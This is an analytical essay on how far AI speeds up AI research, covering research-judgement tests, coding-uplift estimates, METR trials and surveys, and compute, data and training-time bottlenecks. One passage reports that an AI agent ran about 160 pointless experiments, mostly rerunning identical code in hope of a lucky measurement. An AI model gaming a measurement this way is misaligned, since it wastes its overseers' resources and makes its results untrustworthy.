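People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. When the company sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text. This probably understates AI's part in planning, because choosing an experiment may take one sentence, while writing the code for it takes thousands of words. Researchers may also take an agent's advice but still make the decision themselves.

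The tests in the table below provide some direct evidence on AI systems' research judgement. Anthropic ran the first two. Jaffe and Sherburn published TasteVal in October 2026, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor co-led the shadow evaluations the same year.

| Test | AI model | What the AI had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step comparison | Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview | Suggest the next step in a research session that was about to go wrong | Better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time (Opus 4.5) and 64% (Mythos Preview) |
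| Supervision problem | Claude-powered agents | Design and run all the experiments on one problem in AI safety | Closed 97% of a performance gap; two researchers closed 23% |
| TasteVal | Claude Opus 5.5 | Design experiments and draw conclusions on eight research tasks | 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert attempts |
| Shadow evaluations | Claude Opus 4.8 | Write research papers | Authors rejected both papers |

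The next-step comparison uses sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic selected 129 moments when the researcher's next step took the session off course. A model saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

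This selection favours the models because every one of the researchers' choices had turned out badly, so even an ordinary alternative would often look better. Anthropic therefore also tested 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the judge simply favours Claude's answers. If a model's suggestions were preferred 64% of the time when the researcher chose badly and 20% of the time when the researcher chose well, they would be preferred more than half the time overall only if the researcher chose badly at more than two thirds of all moments.

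The improvement from 51% to 64%, between models released about five months apart, is better evidence than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

**The supervision problem** is whether a weaker AI model can reliably train a stronger one. The lowest expected score is the weak model's own, and the highest is the strong model's after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, closing 23% of the gap would mean a score of about 65%, and closing 97% would mean more than 79%. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses and shared their findings with each other. People chose the problem and how to score it, but otherwise played no significant part.

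The comparison with the two researchers is unequal. They worked for about a week, or some 80 hours between them if they kept normal hours, while the agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. The agents' result also failed to transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. A method can do very well on a small test problem partly by exploiting features of that problem, and a system that tries many ideas against a fixed score is good at finding such methods. Still, $18,000 is a small sum for an AI company, so the agents can be useful even if they accomplish less per hour than people do.

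**TasteVal** separates judgement from coding more cleanly. The model designs the experiments and interprets the results, but the same coding agent runs every experiment, so a model can't do better just by writing better code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared Opus 5.5 with the best expert attempt on each task, a more demanding standard than the average expert. An efficiency of 2.3 times means that Opus 5.5 needed roughly 43% as much experimental compute for the same progress.

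This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can have good research judgement, and it counts against the view that only coding has improved. Its main limits are that it covers only eight tasks and that Jaffe and Sherburn chose them. The tasks tested how well AI decides how to investigate a given question, but not how well it decides which questions deserve investigation, which is also a large part of research judgement.

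AI did much worse in the shadow evaluations, where both papers by Claude Opus 4.8 were rejected. Two papers are a very small sample. A model whose papers were good enough half the time would still have a one in four chance of failing twice. AI systems have also sometimes succeeded at similar work. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

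### Why the results can all be true

The tests covered different models, and AI's research judgement is improving quickly. Efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a model released less than four months before Opus 5.5 would only have equalled the best expert attempts, and one released seven months before would have been about half as efficient as those attempts. Opus 4.8 is older than Opus 5.5, so we can't tell from its rejected papers how well Opus 5.5 would do.

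The tasks also differed in how clearly success was defined. On the supervision problem, the agents could check their score after every experiment and drop whatever didn't raise it. A research paper has no such score, so whoever writes one has to notice when an experiment doesn't test the hypothesis or a result has a less interesting explanation.

One bad mistake can also ruin a paper, whereas a model that chooses efficient experiments on most tasks will do well on TasteVal even if it sometimes makes a bad mistake. AI performance is similarly uneven in other work. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, while other AI systems can in some situations predict better than experts which research ideas will work.

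Choosing what to work on for the next several months is probably the judgement that matters most to an AI company, and it is also the hardest to test. In the next-step comparison, the supervision problem and TasteVal, people had already chosen the question. A company could let AI choose a research direction and see the results, but it would rarely learn what the direction it gave up would have produced. Evidence on this judgement will therefore accumulate slowly, even if AI becomes good at it soon.

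## How much does AI-written code speed up AI research?

In spring 2026, the average engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Under one set of plausible assumptions, that makes researchers 2.8 times as productive, algorithmic research 1.8 times as fast and overall AI progress 1.5 times as fast. The gain shrinks at each step because coding is only part of a researcher's job, research also needs compute, and better algorithms are only one source of AI progress. It shrinks further if the new code is worth less than the old.

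### From more code to more research

In July 2026, Kwa used the eightfold figure to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's useful output. An uplift of 2 is equivalent to every researcher working twice as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI has sped up nothing else. With Cobb-Douglas production (σ = 1), the uplift is the square root of the increase in code:

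8^0.5 = 2.83

An eightfold increase is three doublings, and each doubling of code raises research output by 41%.

The exponent is the share of time that coding took before AI. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it. The uplift would be 1.9 if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3 if it took 70%.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, matters much less. The table gives Kwa's results for an eightfold increase in code, assuming coding previously took up half the time.

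| σ | Coding speed per hour, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When σ is 3, code substitutes so well for other work that researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold increase in coding speed is enough. A low σ makes additional code less valuable, but it also means AI must have made coding much faster, freeing more time for other work, and these two effects nearly cancel.

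They cancel so well partly by luck, because the uplift is least sensitive to σ when code output has risen by a factor of about e², or 7.4, which is close to 8. If output keeps growing, σ will matter again. After a 50-fold increase, the same formula would give an uplift of 3.7 with σ at 0.5 and 7.1 with σ at 1.

### When the new code is worth less

The eightfold figure counts every line of code equally, whatever the line does. Anthropic itself warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

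One reason is that AI probably speeds up routine, low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, where a mistake would have serious consequences. Kwa models this by making the speed-up on high-stakes code the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If each kind took half of all coding time before AI, low-stakes coding would now be about 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. This lowers the uplift from 2.83 to about 2.5. The uplift would be 2.3 if low-stakes code had taken 90% of coding time, and 2.7 if it had taken 30%.

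AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and others without it. They wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (range 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is wordier by that factor, output has grown only 4.4-fold.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and newer models don't seem much wordier. That is good reason to think wordiness inflates the total by at most about a factor of two, though correcting for it could still halve the total.

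Some of the code people write with AI works well but adds little to the research. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to chart the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check, neither of which anyone would have done by hand. The CES production function already accounts for some of this, since additional code is worth less and less when σ is low. Kwa also argues that such code must have more than negligible value. If AI makes people at most 25 times as fast at writing it, and they still choose to spend time on it, each piece should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as ordinary code.

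That argument works only if people spend their time where it helps research most. They might instead write more code because doing it with AI is fun. AI agents can also choose badly. In one case that Anthropic published, Claude Mythos Preview finished making a program faster, then used compute on about 160 more experiments from which nobody learned anything. Most of them reran identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement.

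The eightfold average could also overstate the speedup in research. If half of Anthropic's contributors merged as much code as before and the other half merged 15 times as much, the average increase would still be eightfold. Taking the square root for each contributor would give an average uplift of 2.4 instead of 2.83, because the square root grows more slowly than the amount of code. If the increase came mostly from people who work on products, research would have gained less than the company as a whole.

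The next table compares the main discounts. Its last row uses figures suggested by Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of Kwa's note.

| Assumption about the new code | Increase in comparable code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8-fold | 2.8 |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more | 8-fold | 2.3–2.7 |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4-fold | 1.8–2.1 |
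| AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has very little value | about 2.5-fold | 1.6 |

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. He thinks an uplift below 2 would require a lot of wordy, useless or badly chosen code. His estimate leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift in the table's first row would rise to 3.2.

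Others at METR disagree. Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure, and he gives more weight to wordiness and low-value code. His objection is strong, because an estimate of 2.5 is in the middle of the table's second row and so makes almost no allowance for wordiness, although the only measurements Kwa cites suggest a sizeable one. An uplift of about 2 seems at least as well supported. Anthropic could narrow the range by comparing samples of its old and new code and reporting how much time its staff now spend on coding.

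### From productive researchers to faster progress

A researcher who gets twice as much done doesn't make research go twice as fast, because new ideas also need testing, and tests need chips. Ryan Greenblatt proposes a simple formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experimental compute)^0.45

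If uplift and compute both double, research goes twice as fast. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 makes it twice as fast.

The weights are Greenblatt's judgement, and he considers a labour weight anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. An uplift of 2.83 doubles the pace of research if the weight is 0.7, but speeds it up only 1.4-fold if the weight is 0.3. Doubling the pace at that lower weight requires an uplift of 10.

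Research is also only one source of progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't speed up in this calculation. The last column of the table includes both sources.

| Researcher uplift | Speed of algorithmic research | Speed of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's own guess for Anthropic) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
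| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |

This is why estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace of AI differ. Kwa's estimate of 3.5 is for research, while Greenblatt's 5.3 is for all progress. If algorithms account for a little under half of progress, as Genewein and colleagues' yearly rates imply, an uplift of 2.83 would speed up overall progress by only about 35%.

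Anthropic reached a more cautious conclusion in April 2026, in its system card (a company's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Mythos Preview. Its technical staff had reported an uplift of around 4, but the company estimated that this sped up overall progress by "well short of" a factor of two, in a phrase that Kwa quotes from the card. Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas also give less than a doubling for the uplift that either of them believes in, so all three agree that AI had not doubled the pace of progress by that spring.

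Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree about how far off a doubling was. Anthropic estimated that it would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times the observed uplift. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 40 would make algorithmic research more than seven times as fast. The formula gives a threshold of 40 only if labour has a weight of about 0.2 to 0.25, which is below the low end of his range. Greenblatt is very sceptical of Anthropic's figure and asks the company to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it.

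Part of the gap may come from different definitions of doubling. Greenblatt's formula gives the speed of research when the uplift arrives and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling, roughly two years of progress in one, and the company says it expects diminishing returns to raise the required uplift. Keeping the pace doubled for a year takes more uplift than doubling it for a week, but this effect alone seems unlikely to raise the requirement from about 5 to 40.

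Kwa finds the formula's modest results less reassuring than they look because experimental compute is also growing quickly. Anthropic's threshold doesn't count that growth, since AI assistance doesn't cause it. If compute grew eightfold in two years while the uplift reached 3.5, research effort would be about five times as large, although AI assistance alone would have only just doubled it.

### What happened when METR tested it

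Experiments avoid most of these assumptions. In METR's trial from early 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

That slowdown is now out of date, because the developers used models that are now several generations old and coding agents were not yet widespread. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured still matters, because much of the newer evidence is people's own estimates.

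METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), which is equivalent to working about 1.2 times as fast. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't establish a speed-up by itself.

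METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that gain the most from AI. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

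Time was also hard to record because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, so the hours they reported for a task could be too high or too low. METR now considers the results very weak evidence about the size of the effect and is redesigning the experiment.

Neither trial contradicts Kwa. Both measured how long open-source developers took to complete coding tasks, and the second began before Anthropic released the models whose arrival coincided with most of its increase in code. The developers' reluctance to work without AI suggests that they found it more useful than before, but the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping when it wasn't.

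### What people report

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times as long. It also asked them three questions about value, or how much more useful work AI let them produce, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much.

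Estimates of speed are higher than estimates of value because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quick to do. METR gives the example of a worker who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). But the website may be worth very little, and the worker would not have built it without AI. Researcher uplift measures value, so the relevant answers are those between 1.4 and 2.

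METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses records of work that seven of METR's technical staff did with Claude Code in January 2026. It estimates that AI cut the time needed for those tasks by factors of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much AI increased the value of the staff's work, because people who finish some tasks ten times as fast don't necessarily create ten times as much value.

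Even answers about value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed completed its survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been.

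The survey's median respondent estimated in retrospect that the gain in value in March 2025 was 1.3-fold. Developers in METR's first trial, which took place around then, thought they had gained about as much, but they actually worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. If people in 2026 overstated their gains by the same proportion, a reported twofold gain would really be about 1.3-fold. This correction is crude because the two groups differ and users have had another year to learn the tools, but it shows that a survey alone can't establish much about the real gain.

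In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic considers this estimate plausible, though somewhat too high.

Greenblatt objected that the system card gave almost no details of the survey and didn't define productivity. People choose different tasks when they have AI, so even if their current tasks would take four times as long without it, that doesn't show that AI is as useful as quadrupling their working hours. His own guess for the uplift was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, with low confidence. He thought well-informed employees would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he became convinced that the uplift was 4, he would shorten his median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years away to about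 1.3 years.

Anthropic answered part of this criticism in June, when it published the size of the poll and more of the question's wording. It had asked respondents to consider the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless of AI. That wording should reduce the problem of new, low-value tasks, although respondents may not have followed it closely.

Anthropic's other evidence from the same period makes an uplift of 4 look high. In a separate survey, only one of 18 participants thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. In the first weeks of using the model, staff claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but either smaller than it had first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach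 that a person had specified.

This evidence suggests that the uplift at Anthropic was between 1.5 and 2.5 in the spring of 2026. By Greenblatt's formula, algorithmic research would then have been 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as without AI.

### What happens after someone writes the code

Two large studies of programmers show what happens to the gains from faster coding. Neither covers AI research, but both track more of the work than the number of lines of code written.

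*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that were accepted). The company set no limits on AI use, so conditions were unusually good. Merged pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

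AI accounted for only part of that increase. When He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with coworkers in the same month, they estimated a 1.46-fold gain. They are confident that AI had a positive effect but not of its exact size, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

The additional output seems to have been real work. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so people weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces, and new features and bug fixes made up a larger share. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues did not measure how much the added code accomplished. The gain was also 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant.

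The drawback was in code review, where each reviewer's load doubled because the company had three times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, so quality didn't fall suddenly, though this measure would miss code that works now but is hard to build on later.

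This bottleneck might disappear if AI can also review code. Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed code change and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Many of its staff also think Claude's code, which was worse than human code in late 2025, was about as good by mid-2026.

Evidence from elsewhere is less encouraging. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a November study of developers, nearly all of whom had experience with AI review, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. The increase is small for each change, but a team that merges several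 times as many changes has to do the extra review on all of them.

The losses are larger when one follows code all the way to its users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, including autonomous agents, showed these increases:

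| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3-fold |

In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

These results show the risk of inferring productivity from lines of code. Kwa's simplest calculation, the square root of 17.3, would give these developers an uplift of 4.2, but their releases rose by 30%. Releases are an imperfect measure too, because each one can contain more improvements than before. The percentage gains were also largest for developers who had been less active, and 17 times a small amount of code may still not be much. Even so, the gap between 4.2 and 1.3 is too large to ignore.

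Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human work that AI's output can't easily replace, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that σ between AI's output and the human effort that follows it is 0.25, well below Kwa's lower limit of 0.5 for Anthropic. If σ were also 0.25 at Anthropic, Kwa's formula would still give an uplift of about 2.5, but it would imply that AI makes coding about 270 times as fast and that researchers spend only 1.5% of their time on it. It is much more likely that either researchers can make better use of additional code than ordinary developers can, or much of Anthropic's eightfold increase is worth little.

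Researchers may benefit more from AI-written code than ordinary software projects do. Code for an experiment doesn't have to be released to customers, and researchers can discard it once they have the result. An AI company can therefore skip some of the steps where ordinary software projects lose the gains from AI-written code, but it still has to choose the experiments, run them on a limited number of chips and interpret the results.

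## Can the feedback run without more computing power, data and time?

Even if AI systems did all the thinking in AI research, from choosing experiments to interpreting results, they would still need chips to test ideas and train new models, data to train them on, and time for the training runs to finish. A company that doubles the number of AI systems doing its research doesn't automatically get more of any of these, so the feedback could weaken even with no human work slowing it down.

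### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Experiments take up most of the computing power used in AI development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between experimental compute and research labour, whether human or AI. Suppose compute has a weight of 45% in research, as in Greenblatt's formula, and AI labour grows without limit while the chips for experiments stay the same. If σ is 1 or more, research effort also grows without limit. If σ is 0.8, effort can rise at most 24-fold, and if σ is 0.5, at most 2.2-fold.

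*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily compute can replace researchers, the more the companies should have shifted towards compute.

Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers from 27 yearly observations. When they measured raw computing power, their estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. The estimate was −0.10 when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without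 extra experiments.

The same records can support both answers, as a simplified example shows. Suppose pay stays the same, the price of compute halves, and the largest training run becomes ten times as big. A company responds by giving each researcher ten times as much compute. This looks like very easy substitution if we count raw compute, whose price halved. But an experiment on the scale of the largest run now costs five times as much, and the company still buys the same number of them per researcher, as if nothing can replace them.

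So the disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they don't, and σ is above 1, growth on fixed chips accelerates when r is above 1, as before. If they do, and σ is below 1, growth can't keep accelerating even with a high r unless ideas become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by the weight of labour, which is 1.8 with Greenblatt's weight of 55% and 3 with Ho and Whitfill's one third.

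More efficient algorithms don't by themselves remove the need for more computing power. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the old level of capability. But it will also use the better algorithm in its next large training run. If experiments have to keep up with the capability of that model, the company can't run any more of them than before.

Neither estimate of σ is reliable. Taking the size of training runs into account changed the result completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. The estimate of −0.10 has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption also fixes the number of large experiments each company could run. Whitfill and Wu warn that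 the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed, though an error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant.

Companies could get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a run one-thousandth the size is just as informative, a company can do a thousand times as many. But that gain happens only once, so to keep the feedback going, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, until a run one ten-thousandth the size was enough, and then one hundred-thousandth. The rapid gains in experimental efficiency on TasteVal are encouraging, though they cover only eight tasks.

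Chan and colleagues cite two papers as evidence that extrapolation from very small runs already works. One of them, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, also shows how such extrapolation can fail. The paper underestimated how quickly training data should grow for large models, partly because its experiments were too small. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the estimate in 2022.

### Improvements that depend on scale

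Training compute also affects how much an improvement helps. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an earlier network design for language. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Most other improvements they tested helped about as much at every scale.

They then extrapolated to the size of 2023 training runs. Because the gains multiply, the last column shows each gain's share of the total doublings.

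| Improvement | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Corrected balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

At the smallest scale, the tested improvements together gave less than a tenfold gain. The figures for 2023 are uncertain because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (adjustable settings), and extending the trend to far larger models magnifies any small error in it.

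If the result is roughly right, some of what looks like steady progress in algorithms comes from growth in compute. If nobody had improved on the Transformer but companies had kept training larger ones, the efficiency of these models relative to the LSTM would still have risen every year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with size. Their efficiency relative to the original Transformer would not have risen.

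This is a serious problem for forecasts that use past estimates of r, because those estimates come from years when training compute was growing fast. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate that, if training runs had stayed at a fixed, small size after 2017, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. If fixed compute also roughly halves r, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, all too low for acceleration. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which otherwise expects the feedback to be strong, says this problem could very plausibly block it.

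Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Forecasts usually assume that capability is algorithmic efficiency times training compute, A × T. In the extreme case, it is:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. A better algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to take advantage of it.

| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability if it equals A × T | Capability if it equals min(A, T) × T |
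|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

With T fixed at 100, capability stops rising when A reaches 100. AI researchers could still make algorithms ten times as efficient, but the next model would be no better at research than the last, so the feedback would stop. If training compute then doubled, capability would quadruple, because the company could use algorithms it already had.

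Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because companies kept building larger models and rewarded such discoveries. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but university researchers have for years had good reason to look for such algorithms, and progress at small scale has still been much slower. A much larger automated workforce might do better.

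### Who makes the data?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of the gain people attribute to algorithms comes from data, a view Anson Ho of Epoch AI shares. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3 has practically the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to larger datasets that more closely match the tasks people care about. He draws on experience and gives no detailed measurements, but he proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

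Patel and Han ran a small version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), using model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The newest data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest design cut it 3.7-fold. This supports Millidge's claim for small models. The result may not hold for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poorer text too. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic (AI-generated) data.

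How the need for data affects the feedback depends on who makes the data. Much of it comes from the internet, or from experts whom AI companies pay to write questions, worked answers and practice tasks. Adding AI researchers doesn't make those experts write faster. Chan and colleagues also cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

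AI can produce some of the data itself. A model learns from its own successful attempts at automatically checked tasks, which are now common in mathematics and coding. This method suits AI research well because an agent can change training code and measure whether the new model learns faster. It is harder to use in biology, where checking an answer may take a slow and expensive experiment. AI might therefore improve quickly at AI research while progress in other fields depends on data from the real world.

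Until AI becomes better than the people who supply its examples, developers can improve their data by filtering out bad text or paying better experts, according to Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks. After that, AI has to create examples better than any that exist. It could do so by thinking for longer about each one, or by setting problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Today AI also has the advantage of millions of human-written pages about current methods, but nobody would have written about the methods that AI had just invented.

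Forethought expects these problems to slow progress without preventing acceleration, because they make every improvement harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If the lack of human data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the delay compounds, multiplying the times by 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4, they take 18, about 20 and about 23 months, and progress slows down.

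The conclusion therefore depends on the handicap staying constant, and nobody has measured whether it would. In AI research, automatic checks are a good reason to expect it won't grow much. That makes data a weaker objection to the software feedback than compute is, although a lack of data could still greatly delay the use of AI in other work.

### Waiting for training runs

Chan and colleagues say that training runs can currently take three months or more. Epoch AI found that training times for leading models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that companies will reach this limit around 2027.

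In some forecasts, efficiency doubles in less time than even a three-month training run takes. In Chan and colleagues' calculation of a tenfold pace after 17 months, this is true of every doubling from the third onwards. The calculation can be right only if most improvements start helping the AI researchers without a training run that long.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models how such a delay limits the feedback. It uses a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease. If the number is above 1, gains grow from cycle to cycle. At 1.4, for example, an extra gain of 1% can lead to a further gain of up to 1.4% after one development cycle, and another of up to 2% after the next. The number already accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

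However fast the research goes, a gain can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.4, the cycle length therefore sets these limits:

| Length of one cycle | Most that a gain can multiply in a year |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2-fold |
| 3 months | 3.8-fold |
| 1 month | 57-fold |

More staff and money can bring progress closer to the limit for a given cycle, but not past it. The cycle lengths in the paper's scenarios, from about four months to a year, are assumptions, not measurements.

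Companies can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, the additional training that follows the long initial run. They can also deploy some improvements without any new training, such as code that makes a finished model cheaper to run.

More efficient training also helps, but a company has to choose how to use the gain. If efficiency rises fourfold, it can train the same model in a quarter of the time, train a model with four times the effective compute in the same time, or halve the time and double the effective compute. Training runs have become longer in recent years even though efficiency has improved, so companies have evidently preferred better models to shorter runs. They might choose differently if a new model could immediately speed up millions of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far any of these methods can go.

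### The slower loop through revenue

The argument so far assumes a fixed number of chips, but better AI also earns money that can buy more of them. Suppose a company owns chips worth $10 billion, earns $6 billion a year from them after running costs, and spends half of that on more chips. Its stock of chips grows by 30% in the first year. If the new chips earn as much as the old ones, the stock keeps growing by 30% a year, like Yudkowsky's reinvested bond but at a much higher rate of interest.

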